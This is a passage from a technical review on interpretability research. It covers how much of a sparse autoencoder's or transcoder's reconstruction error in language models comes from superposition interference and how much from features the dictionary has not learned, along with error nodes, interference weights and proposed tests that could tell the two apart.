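Reconstructions behave much like real activations under these tests. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), the output changed fastest after about 41 steps when an activation moved toward a real activation or that activation's reconstruction, and after about 52 steps when it moved toward a random activation. Losing the residual therefore makes little difference to how GPT-2 responds to a change of direction. But the same paper found no plateaus around activations assembled from a selection of latents. A sparse sum of dictionary directions is evidently not enough to produce a plateau, although the selected latents may also have formed combinations that never occur in text.

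### What each part of the error costs

Engels and colleagues measured the effects of the residual's linear and nonlinear parts separately, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They replaced the activation with its reconstruction plus one of the two parts, and measured how much of the lost prediction accuracy this restored. Each part restored roughly as much as its size would suggest, though the linear part perhaps restored slightly more.

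This result is some evidence against the idea that the persistent linear error is harmless interference. For the dictionary with 16,000 latents, the fitted curves give a linear error of 0.189 of the variance, of which 0.064 would persist in larger dictionaries. If this persistent third had no effect on the model, restoring the linear error should have helped noticeably less than its size suggested. The measurement is coarse and comes from one layer, but it suggests that harmless noise does not make up a large share of the linear error.

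However, removing interference can still make the model perform worse. Interference is a fixed function of the active features, so a later layer could compute a correction from those features without reading the interference itself. Suppose an earlier layer writes interference $e$, and a later layer always writes $-e$ when the same features are active. If an experimenter removes $e$ between the two layers, the later layer still writes $-e$, which is now an error in the residual stream. The model's performance drops even though $e$ carried no information that it needed.

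### Error nodes in circuit graphs

Most nodes in a circuit graph are latents, and error nodes represent the residuals. Samuel Marks and colleagues build sparse feature circuits using latents from autoencoders for the residual stream and for attention and MLP outputs. To test a circuit, they fix the nodes outside it at their average values and check whether the model still gives the right answer. Fixing the residual-stream error nodes this way disrupts the model severely, while fixing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs has much less effect.

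An error node can be essential to the answer without representing anything about the text, so its importance doesn't show that it contains features. A layer that removes noise has to write the exact negative of that noise, as the earlier derivation showed. If the dictionary misses this term, the term ends up in the error node for the layer's output. Removing the node then leaves the original noise in the stream, where later layers may amplify it.

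This argument fits sublayer outputs best, but in the measurements, error nodes for the residual stream matter more than those for MLP outputs. If error nodes mattered mainly because they cancel noise, we would expect the reverse, because much of what the residual-stream nodes carry would be the noise itself. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a residual-stream error node holds whatever the dictionary misses from all earlier layers. Still, the pattern fits missing features better than noise cancellation.

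A preliminary experiment on Gemma 2 2B looked more closely at these nodes in a grammatical task. After a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate", the model has to choose a verb that agrees with "girls". The experiment scores an altered model $C$ by its faithfulness,

$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb form, $M$ is the intact model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node at its average. The score explodes when the intact model has hardly any preference, because the denominator is then close to zero. The researchers therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 sentences on which the model was confident. This mattered a great deal: on the remaining sentences, the average faithfulness of one circuit of about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53.

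They then set the residual-stream error nodes at the last word to their averages in all but the final two layers, and faithfulness dropped to 0.13. Restoring the original values of the 25 most important latents in layers 18 and 19 raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85, so much of the damage came from later latents that the model could no longer compute properly. No small group of layers was solely responsible. Setting error nodes to their averages in short runs of early layers did only mild damage, while doing so in all layers from 11 to 18 lowered faithfulness to about 0.3.

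The researchers suspected that the error nodes hold unfinished versions of features that several layers build up together, but acknowledged that ordinary unlearned features could also explain the errors. A commenter suggested that removing the residual may instead produce an activation unlike any the later layers received in training, causing them to fail for reasons unrelated to the residual's content. The commenter proposed restoring the linear and nonlinear errors separately to find out which matters.

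The researchers replied that when they inserted the error nodes from a sentence with a singular subject into the matching plural sentence, or the reverse, the model shifted toward the verb form of the sentence the nodes came from. The nodes therefore carry information about the particular sentence, and the commenter agreed that this weakened the objection.

Interference also varies from sentence to sentence, because it depends on which features are active. But accidental overlap should push the verb toward the right form in some layers and toward the wrong one in others, and only one error node in the circuit, at layer 24, pushed it toward the wrong one. Missing or unfinished features are therefore a better explanation than interference for this task, though one grammatical task in one model can't support a general estimate.

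### The replacement score

Newer circuit graphs use transcoders, so their error nodes carry the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder fails to predict. Shi and colleagues report that Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues (2025) compared two setups on an 18-layer model, one with a transcoder for each layer and one with a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can write to several later layers. Each setup had 10 million latents in total. The replacement score, which is the share of influence from the input to the output that travels only along paths without error nodes, was 0.37 for the per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder.

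The remaining 39 percent is not 39 percent of the variance. A path drops out of the score if it meets a single error node, so errors compound along it. The completeness score avoids this compounding by measuring only how much of the direct input to the graph's nodes comes from something other than error nodes. It hardly changed. If every step loses the same share of influence to error nodes, raising the completeness score to the power of the average path length should roughly give the replacement score:

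| | One transcoder per layer | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Average path length | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Completeness raised to the path length | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Measured replacement score | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The agreement is close for such a crude calculation. If only completeness had improved, from 0.78 to 0.80, the estimate would have risen from 0.40 to just 0.44. Nearly all of the gain comes from shorter paths rather than a smaller share of error at each step. Shorter paths are easier to read but may be less accurate, as in the Boolean toy network described earlier.

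Even at a single step, an error node's influence can't be inferred from its variance, because a small error along directions that matter for the answer has a strong influence, while a much larger error in other directions has none. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split concept vectors into two components, one of which held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Exchanging that component between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when the rest of the vector was exchanged.

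A graph can also fail for reasons that neither score measures. Researchers who built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku got a satisfying explanation, by their own judgment, for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The share of prompts without one is not an estimate of how much of the model's activity is error.

### How much transcoder error could be interference

The ceilings for autoencoders do not apply to transcoders because a transcoder has a different target. That target can include both new interference from the MLP and terms that cancel older interference.

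A rough calculation shows how much the cancelling terms alone could contribute to a transcoder's error. Suppose interference makes up 0.064 of the residual stream's variance, the upper limit set by the persistent linear error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Suppose also that the MLP's output has a tenth of the stream's variance and that the transcoder has an FVU of 0.25. These last two values are assumed, not measured. If the MLP cancels half of the interference, it writes a term with half the interference's length and a quarter of its variance, or 0.016 of the stream's variance. That is 16 percent of the variance of the MLP's output. If the transcoder reproduces none of this term, the term accounts for 64 percent of the transcoder's error.

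| Part of the interference that the layer cancels | Share of the layer's output variance | Share of the transcoder's error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 25% | 4% | 16% |
| 50% | 16% | 64% |

Interference could therefore account for anywhere from a few percent to more than half of a transcoder's error, or close to none of it if the stream contains much less interference than the ceiling allows. The share depends mostly on how much noise each layer cancels, which nobody has measured in a language model. New interference created by the layer itself would add to that share.

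No published estimate seems to isolate the share of transcoder error due to interference, and existing methods are poorly suited to measuring it. The regression that separates linear from nonlinear error in autoencoders does not carry over directly. A feature that the MLP has just computed, such as the AND of two others, is usually not a linear function of the layer's input, so the regression would misclassify it as nonlinear error if the transcoder missed it. Replacement scores measure the influence of error on an answer but don't distinguish between kinds of error. Removing an error node doesn't separate them either, since the model can depend on both a missing feature and a noise-cancelling term.

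### Interference weights

In circuit analysis, "interference" can also refer to connections between features instead of parts of an activation. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic's interpretability team, describes a layer that writes features into a narrow space and a later layer that reads them back. Multiplying the two sets of weights gives one number, called a virtual weight, for each pair of features. When there are more features than dimensions, some virtual weights are nonzero only because the features' directions overlap.

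The triangle of three features in two dimensions is the simplest example. If the later layer reads each feature along the direction in which the earlier layer wrote it, the virtual weights are

$$U = W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The network needs only the diagonal weights of $1$, which pass each feature to itself. The six weights of $-\tfrac12$ are interference weights, which connect unrelated features. Someone who read the circuit from this matrix would wrongly conclude that each feature's function is to inhibit the other two.

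Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. Under the first, interference is the difference between the observed weights and those of an ideal network with room for every feature. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it alone lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. The definitions can give different results for a useful connection whose weight is slightly too large or too small. The first counts that error as interference, while the second counts the whole weight as real because removing it would raise the loss.

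In a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, real weights were easy to distinguish from interference weights. Two networks trained from different random starting points had the same real weights but unrelated interference weights. A harder task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, produced real and interference weights of overlapping sizes, so discarding small weights did not separate them. Rules based on how often a connection is active, or how strongly it affects its target, require less computation than measuring the loss but are only approximate. Olah and colleagues call the work very preliminary and express low confidence in its claims.

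They also argue that the distinction matters in practice, because a description of a network that holds for all inputs has to be read from its weights, and interference weights fill it with connections that make no sense. A graph for a single prompt largely avoids this problem because it includes only the features active on that prompt. It is an open question whether safety researchers can ignore interference weights, since one hypothesis is that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail.

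### Which connections help in a one-layer transformer

The toy networks do not show that language models have interference weights. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*) looked for them in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. The model has a width of 256, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalization, so they could multiply its matrices together exactly. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder with 4,096 latents and wrote out every connection among tokens, positions, latents and outputs. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

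They scored these weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to output token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activity of the source and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$. The formula estimates the KL divergence that removing the weight would cause. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is missing, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. It is the more direct test of interference, but it takes so much computation that Turner and colleagues measured it only for samples of weights and for selected examples.

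For example, when the model predicts the last letter of "ACETYLCHOLINE", the largest virtual weight from the preceding token "IN" to the output raises the score of "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, this weight can only make the predictions worse. Yet it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token, because other parts of the network make "utions" very unlikely. This brings the factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ close to zero, so the final softmax suppresses the error much as a threshold would. When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, the correct "E" rose to second place.

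Some large weights are helpful, such as the largest weights for a latent that responds to Chinese text, which favored Chinese punctuation and the first bytes of Chinese characters. Effectiveness is also an imperfect filter, since weights of moderate effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful. However, all of the most effective weights in the sample were helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

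Most connections matter very little. The intact model has a loss of 3.38 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Removing the least effective 70 percent of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48 percent had positive average helpfulness, and about 13 percent had no effect. The positive effects in the sample added up to roughly 13 times the negative ones.

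Scaled up to all 331 million weights, the negative effects would come to about 0.5 nats per token and the positive effects to about 6. These totals are rough, because the effects of separate weights do not simply add up and some of the small negative estimates are statistical noise. For comparison, the whole network improves on random guessing by 4.94 nats. Interference in the connections therefore does measurable harm, but the harm is small relative to what the network gains.

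Filtering out the interference did not leave a simple circuit. Preserving 90 percent of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4 percent of the virtual weights, and preserving 99 percent would take 13.6 percent. Even 2.4 percent is about 8 million weights, more than twice the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better basis, perhaps one that groups tokens by language or part of speech, would give a sparser description.

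This is the clearest direct evidence that a trained language model tolerates interference. Some of it comes from connections that run straight from input tokens to output tokens, where both ends are known exactly. Because no dictionary is involved, that part of the evidence does not measure interference in a residual. For example, the connection from "IN" to "utions" changes an output score but leaves nothing for a dictionary to explain.

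Interference weights can still cause residuals, because an unwanted connection into a neuron can create an interaction term that a dictionary may miss. Turner and colleagues do not measure this effect, since they add the transcoder's error back to the output unchanged and leave it out of both scores. Their model also has only one layer, so no later MLP could learn to cancel the error.

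## How to tell interference from features the dictionary has not learned

A dictionary's residual mixes any interference with everything else the dictionary missed. The table lists six ways to separate interference from unlearned features.

| Test | Unlearned features predict | Interference predicts | What could mislead | Run so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Width at fixed L0 | New latents take up the error | Error stays, or new latents respond only to particular combinations | Very rare features, undertraining | Yes for the error, partly for the new latents |
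| 2. Co-activity | Pairs of latents add little to single latents | Pairs predict held-out residuals better | Conjunction features, shared topics, encoder mistakes | Partly, without controls |
| 3. Recurrence | Same direction in many contexts and in retrained networks | Direction tied to one combination and one network | Interference that networks share, unstable dictionaries | Mostly in toy networks |
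| 4. Layers | Later layers read it | An MLP writes it, later layers cancel or ignore it | Unfinished or erased features | No |
| 5. Intervention | Specific and useful effect | Little effect, or harm | Interference with specific effects | Partly |
| 6. Known answer | A complete dictionary leaves nothing | A complete dictionary leaves a remainder | A network that does not compute in superposition | Rough calculations only |

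### What new latents take up

The error curves from the width test are ambiguous, because very rare features can produce a level curve and frequent interactions a falling one.

The new latents are more informative than the curve. Bussmann and colleagues (2024), cited by Engels and colleagues, compared small and large dictionaries and found that some latents in the larger ones stood for features the smaller ones lacked, while others were finer versions of an existing latent. A latent for interference would be active only when two particular latents of the smaller dictionary are both active. One could search for such latents by predicting each new latent from the old ones, first singly and then in pairs. This method is only a proposal, and it would also pick up useful conjunctions.

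### Regressing the residual on pairs of latents

If interference comes from pairs of features, the residual should depend on which latents are active together. The crudest check is to count the active latents. The squared length of a residual made of unlearned features should grow roughly in proportion to the number of active features. Pair interference should grow with the number of pairs, which rises from 45 to 190 when the number of active features doubles from 10 to 20. In Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues found that the number of active latents was a much worse predictor of the residual's size than the activation was. This is only weak evidence against interference, because a dictionary that misses many features also miscounts the active ones.

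A regression can use the identity of the latents as well as their number. Let $r$ be the residual on a token and $z_i$ the activation of latent $i$. The test compares two predictions:

$$r \approx c + \sum_i z_i\, a_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad r \approx c + \sum_i z_i\, a_i + \sum_{i<j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij}$$

The regression estimates the vectors $c$, $a_i$ and $b_{ij}$. The main result is how much the products reduce the squared error on held-out text, as a share of the residual's squared length. The full procedure below is a proposal; published work covers only parts of it.

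1. Split the text by document, so that no passage contributes to both fitting and evaluation.
2. On each token, keep the active latents but recompute their values by least squares, and take the residual from this improved reconstruction.
3. Fit the single-latent regression. Include the identity of the token and the number of active latents as further predictors.
4. Add the products, with a penalty that shrinks poorly supported vectors toward zero, and compare the held-out errors.
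5. Repeat everything on the dictionary's own reconstructions with some latents hidden, as Engels and colleagues did in their calibration. The artificial residual then consists only of "unlearned" features.

Any gain from pairs in the last step comes from features occurring together in text, so only a larger gain on the real residual would suggest an interaction. The baseline is imperfect because the hidden latents are features that the dictionary learned, which are probably more common than the ones it missed.

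The regression needs a lot of text. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs. If 60 latents are active per token, all equally common and independent, each token has 1,770 active pairs and a given pair occurs about once in 75,000 tokens. Suppose pair interference makes up a third of the residual and all pairs contribute equally. Each active pair then contributes 1/5,310 of the residual's squared length. Estimating a pair's vector from $n$ occurrences adds noise of about $1/n$ of the residual's squared length, so without shrinkage the estimate makes predictions worse until the pair has occurred 5,310 times, which takes about 400 million tokens. With the best shrinkage, the regression recovers a fraction $n/(n + 5{,}310)$ of the interference. From 100 million tokens it would explain about 7 percent of the residual, although interference makes up 33 percent.

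Another proposal, which would need less text, is to estimate each pair's vector twice, from separate halves of the data, and take the inner product of the two estimates. Their errors are independent, so on average the inner product equals the squared length of the true vector. If the noise is spread evenly over 3,584 dimensions, about 90 occurrences of a pair in each half are enough for its signal to match the noise, and averaging over many pairs reduces the noise further. This measures how much pair interaction there is without having to predict it well.

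### Two partial runs

The closest published attempt is by Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, who used a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and a dictionary of 50,000 latents. A second model predicted the residual from the latents, with one linear part and one part for products. To avoid a separate vector for every pair, it gave each latent a short list of 300 numbers, $v_i$, and computed

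$$\sum_{i<j} (v_i z_i)(v_j z_j) = \tfrac12\Big[\Big(\sum_i v_i z_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i (v_i z_i)^2\Big]$$

separately for each of the 300 positions. After training on 5 million tokens, the held-out error fell from 0.367 to 0.281, a drop of 23 percent. The linear part supplied 95.5 percent of the size of the correction and the products 4.5 percent. If the improvement divides in the same way, products removed about 1 percent of the original error.

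The figure does not set an upper limit on interference. Claflin allowed the dictionary only its 250 strongest latents on each token. Without this restriction its error was 0.136, so much of the residual probably came from latents that the dictionary had already learned but was not allowed to use, and a linear model can partly recover these from correlated latents that remain. There was also too little data to detect evenly spread interference. With 250 of 50,000 latents active, a typical pair would occur about 125 times in 5 million tokens, but learning a separate vector for each pair would require about 93,000 occurrences under the assumptions above. Giving each latent 300 numbers that all its pairs share reduces the data needed, but each of the 300 positions works like one neuron that squares its input, and a real MLP sublayer has thousands of neurons.

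In a second version, Claflin trained the dictionary and both parts together. The linear part alone reduced the excess KL divergence from inserting reconstructions by 50.9 percent, the products alone reduced it by 8.6 percent, and the two together reduced it by 51.9 percent. The linear part could therefore capture most of what the products captured.

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) adds products of two and three latents to the decoder. It compares this decoder with an ordinary one on four language models, using three autoencoder designs for each and 64 active latents. An ordinary decoder is the special case in which the products have zero weight, so with ideal training the extended decoder could not do worse. But its error was slightly higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, equal in two and lower in three. The products did not consistently reduce error, but this decoder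 could have represented little diffuse interference, because its pair terms can write only into a subspace with about 6 to 11 percent of the activation's dimensions. If interference were spread evenly over all dimensions, the pair terms could remove at most that share of it.

### Conjunctions, shared topics and encoder mistakes

A gain from pairs can have causes other than interference, and the hardest to exclude is a rare conjunction feature. One of the strongest interactions that Koromilas and colleagues found joins a latent for "star" with a latent for "coffee" and "tea" in passages about Starbucks. If the network has a Starbucks feature and the dictionary lacks it, the residual contains the same vector whenever both latents are active, and the regression cannot distinguish that vector from interference. Other pairs resemble this one. A language model rated 70,000 of the learned pairs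 on how well the interaction matched a concept combining the two latents, and 12 percent scored above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The distribution of pair vector sizes can help distinguish the two. Conjunction features should produce large vectors for a few pairs, while diffuse interference should produce small vectors for a great many. A study should therefore report both the gain and how many pairs account for half of it. A frequent, large interference term would still look like a conjunction feature.

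Two latents that share a topic can show a pair effect even when they don't interact. Suppose the dictionary lacks a chemistry feature that is active on 1 percent of tokens. Latents for "acid" and "solution" are each active on half of the chemistry tokens and on 2 percent of the others, independently within each group. The missing feature is present on 0.3 percent of tokens with neither latent, 11 percent with exactly one and 86 percent with both. Adding the two latents' separate effects would predict only 23 percent for tokens with both, so including their product improves the prediction considerably. The artificial residuals in the last step of the procedure should reveal this effect. A missing topic also gives many pairs of latents the same residual direction, while interference gives each pair its own.

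Experiments can also break the link with topics by choosing which latents are active. One could insert a second latent's direction at the input of an MLP sublayer and measure how the output changes. Interference should appear immediately, but the chemistry feature should not. A related proposal computes the interaction term for each token by running the sublayer itself on all active latents together, on each one alone and on none, which takes 62 runs for 60 latents. The normalization before the sublayer should keep its scale from the full activation. If the transcoder's residual varies with the computed term on held-out text, part of the residual comes from interaction. This method doesn't require estimates for millions of pairs of latents, but it cannot distinguish a useful AND from an accidental interaction.

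Thresholds can make encoder mistakes look like interactions between pairs of latents. Suppose the encoder mistakenly adds 0.3 times the value of latent B to its reading of latent A. When B is active alone, this amount stays below A's threshold and causes no error. When both are active, the encoder overestimates A, so the error occurs only for the pair. This error lies along A's direction. Costa and Tolooshams note that when the active latents have their best possible values, the residual is perpendicular to all of their directions. The second step of the procedure therefore removes the error, but it also removes any real interference in those directions, which makes the test conservative.

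Recomputing the values does not help when the encoder has chosen the wrong latents. A stronger search can check for this, although in Gemma 2 9B it reduced the error by only a few percent. Another control compares the pair effects in the residual with the overlap between the latents' directions. If the effects mostly follow the overlap, the encoder is a likely cause.

An AND that no later layer uses fits the descriptions of both interference and a feature the dictionary has not learned. No regression on activations can distinguish the two, because they differ in what later layers do with the term. Shi and colleagues grade evidence about features in a similar way. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom of their scale, and a claim near the top requires an intervention and a measured change in behavior.

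### Recurrence across contexts and seeds

An unlearned feature should add the same direction to the residual in many contexts, alongside different features, while an interference vector should appear only with the combination of features that causes it. One way to check is to train a second dictionary on the residual and see whether each of its latents occurs with varied latents of the first dictionary or always with the same pair. Engels and colleagues trained such dictionaries on both parts of the residual but did not examine which latents of the first dictionary were active at the same time.

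A second kind of recurrence is whether a component returns after retraining, and the result depends on whether one retrains the dictionary or the network. A new dictionary trained on the same network will learn the same frequent interference again, because the network still produces it. A new network trained from a different random start should keep the useful features but have different accidental overlaps. In the toy networks of the Transformer Circuits Thread, real weights returned after retraining but interference weights did not. Two language models do not share coordinates, so one would compare when their components are active on the same text instead of comparing their directions.

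In language models, recurrence across networks is weaker evidence for a feature than the toy result suggests. *Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, reports that counterintuitive interference between features transfers across architectures and training methods, and that one can use it to influence other models. Some overlap between features reflects relationships in the training data, so networks trained on similar text may develop similar interference. A lack of recurrence doesn't prove interference either, because different training runs can produce different dictionaries for the same activations, and a real feature may appear in only one of them.

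### Following a component through the layers

Interference from computation begins in a nonlinear layer and has no use afterwards. A component already present in the token's embedding therefore cannot be interference of this kind. To test a component that appears later, one would find the sublayer that writes it and measure how the following sublayers respond. No published study seems to have done this for the parts of a residual, so the measurements here are proposals.

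One measurement looks for the negative of the component $c$ in later outputs, on ordinary tokens where $c$ occurs. Another adds a small extra amount $\varepsilon$ of the component to the activation and records the response along the same direction:

$$s = \frac{c \cdot \big[\text{MLP}(x + \varepsilon c) - \text{MLP}(x)\big]}{\varepsilon\, \|c\|^2}$$

An $s$ of $-1$ means that the sublayer removes the extra amount completely, and 0 means that it does not respond in that direction. If a sublayer reads the interference and rounds it off, $s$ is negative. The two measurements can disagree if the sublayer instead computes a fixed correction from the features that caused the interference. It then writes $-c$ on ordinary text but does not remove the extra amount, so $s$ is near 0.

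Cancellation does not prove that a component was interference, because a network might also erase a feature it no longer needs or revise one that is still incomplete. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, which describes the error-node experiments on Gemma 2 2B, suggests that a dictionary could miss components that several layers build up together because they may be small and occupy several dimensions, and so would use up several latents for little gain. A component that is never cancelled may still be interference, since later thresholds can filter out its effects while it stays in the residual stream.

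Evidence that a later layer reads the component is more useful. If the component activates a downstream latent, and that latent helps the model on the same tokens, the component is a feature under almost any definition.

### Removing or swapping the component

A missing feature should have a specific effect, as when the error nodes of a singular sentence pushed Gemma 2 2B toward a singular verb. Interference can also do specific harm, rather than only raising the overall loss, because it depends on which features are active. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) ranks combinations of concepts by the overlap among the features they activate and finds that this ranking predicts where language models make mistakes.

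Whether removing a component makes the model's predictions better or worse is therefore a better guide than how specific the effect is. Removing a useful feature should make predictions worse on average, while removing interference should not. Later layers may write a fixed correction that cancels the component, so the experiment would have to remove both together. It would also need a large sample, because a small one may contain none of the inputs on which a rarely useful feature helps.

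Random interventions can also measure how far the effects of latents depend on one another. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* keeps random subsets of a token's latents and defines $\text{SAR}_1$ as the share of the variation in behavior that no sum of single-latent effects explains. If pair effects are also allowed, $\text{SAR}_2$ is left. Pairs then account for

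$$\rho_2 = \frac{\text{SAR}_1 - \text{SAR}_2}{\text{SAR}_1}$$

of the interaction. Because chance decides which latents stay, topics that bring latents together in text cannot create a false interaction. The measure still concerns latents that the dictionary already has, and a high value may come from a later layer that combines them usefully. It would complement a pair regression on the residual but could not replace it.

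### A network with a known answer

All of these tests need calibration on a case where the true amount of interference is known. An experimenter could take a network that computes in superposition and whose features they control, then fit its activations using the exact feature values, with one direction for each feature and one for every result that later layers are supposed to use. Because this dictionary would include every feature and result, and its coefficients would be exact, the remaining error would be interference.

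The rough calculations for the fourth-power network and the AND network follow this plan. The next step would be to train ordinary dictionaries of several widths on the same activations, apply the other tests to their residuals and compare the results with the known remainder. The activations in *SynthSAEBench* could serve as a control because they contain no interference, so any interference the tests detected there would be a false positive.

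The original compressed-computation network would be a bad choice because of the mixing term that Bhagat and colleagues found. The network from *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* is a better candidate. Borobia and colleagues describe its readout as a pseudoinverse of its encoder, the standard way to undo a linear map as nearly as possible, so the experimenter knows both how the network writes features and how it reads them. But it cannot be used to test cancellation, which requires at least two computing layers and several active features per input.

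A test with a known answer also has to define what counts as correct. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested methods for ranking the virtual weights in a toy model of interference weights. Setting the weights ranked lowest by the paper's new method to zero gave the network a lower loss than it had when intact, but a gradient-based method was best at identifying the weights known to be important. A test for interference in activations could likewise pick out different terms depending on whether it looks for those that are harmful or those that an ideal network would not have.

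### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Parameter decomposition divides the network's weights into parts, so it does not have to reconstruct activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each piece reads the activation along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact. A second network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each piece on each token, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a number between $g_c$ and 1 and requires the model's output to stay the same. Some of these numbers are random, and an adversary chooses others to change the output as much as possible.

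The method distinguishes pieces that respond to an activation from pieces that the output depends on. Bushnaq and colleagues expect superposition to cause more responses than are necessary, so a piece that responds strongly but is unimportant to the output is a natural candidate for interference. About 10,000 of the 38,912 pieces were in use, and the output depended on an average of 205 per token.

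Removing the unneeded pieces raised the loss. The original model had a loss of 2.71 nats per token. The loss was 2.72 with all pieces in place but without $\Delta$, 2.84 with unneeded pieces weakened at random, and 2.94 with only the needed pieces. If everything the method classed as unneeded were harmful interference, the loss should have fallen. Some of those pieces must be useful, or the remaining pieces must depend on them.

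The adversarial results are less reassuring. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination of unneeded pieces, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical case in which an adversary causes this kind of damage by exploiting random interference in unused circuitry. To illustrate, suppose each of 9,800 unneeded pieces shifts some output by a small random amount. Together they typically shift it by about 100 times the effect of one piece, because most of the effects cancel. An adversary who removes only the pieces that push in one direction shifts it by about 3,900 times that effect.

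So interference that is harmless in normal use can become large when someone selects it. But the 40.2 is not a measurement of interference, because the method may have classed some important pieces as unneeded. Bushnaq and colleagues think a better decomposition could be substantially more robust. They also argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, since it could rule out short descriptions that are accurate in almost every practical case.

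A more basic limit is that the pieces are linear, while the interference that leaves a residual arises at the neurons. Two pieces can both be necessary on a token and still interfere at a neuron they share, so removing unneeded pieces does not remove that interaction. Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary results on such interactions, which suggest they may be simpler than in the worst case.

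One could still check weights and activations against each other by running the small model twice on the same text, once intact and once with only the needed pieces, and subtracting the activations at a chosen layer. The difference is what the unneeded pieces contribute. If a dictionary's residual on the intact model closely followed this difference, and the difference did not improve the predictions, much of the residual would be interference by a criterion that does not depend on the dictionary. This experiment, also a proposal, would miss interference between needed pieces, and its result would depend on the threshold for calling a piece needed.
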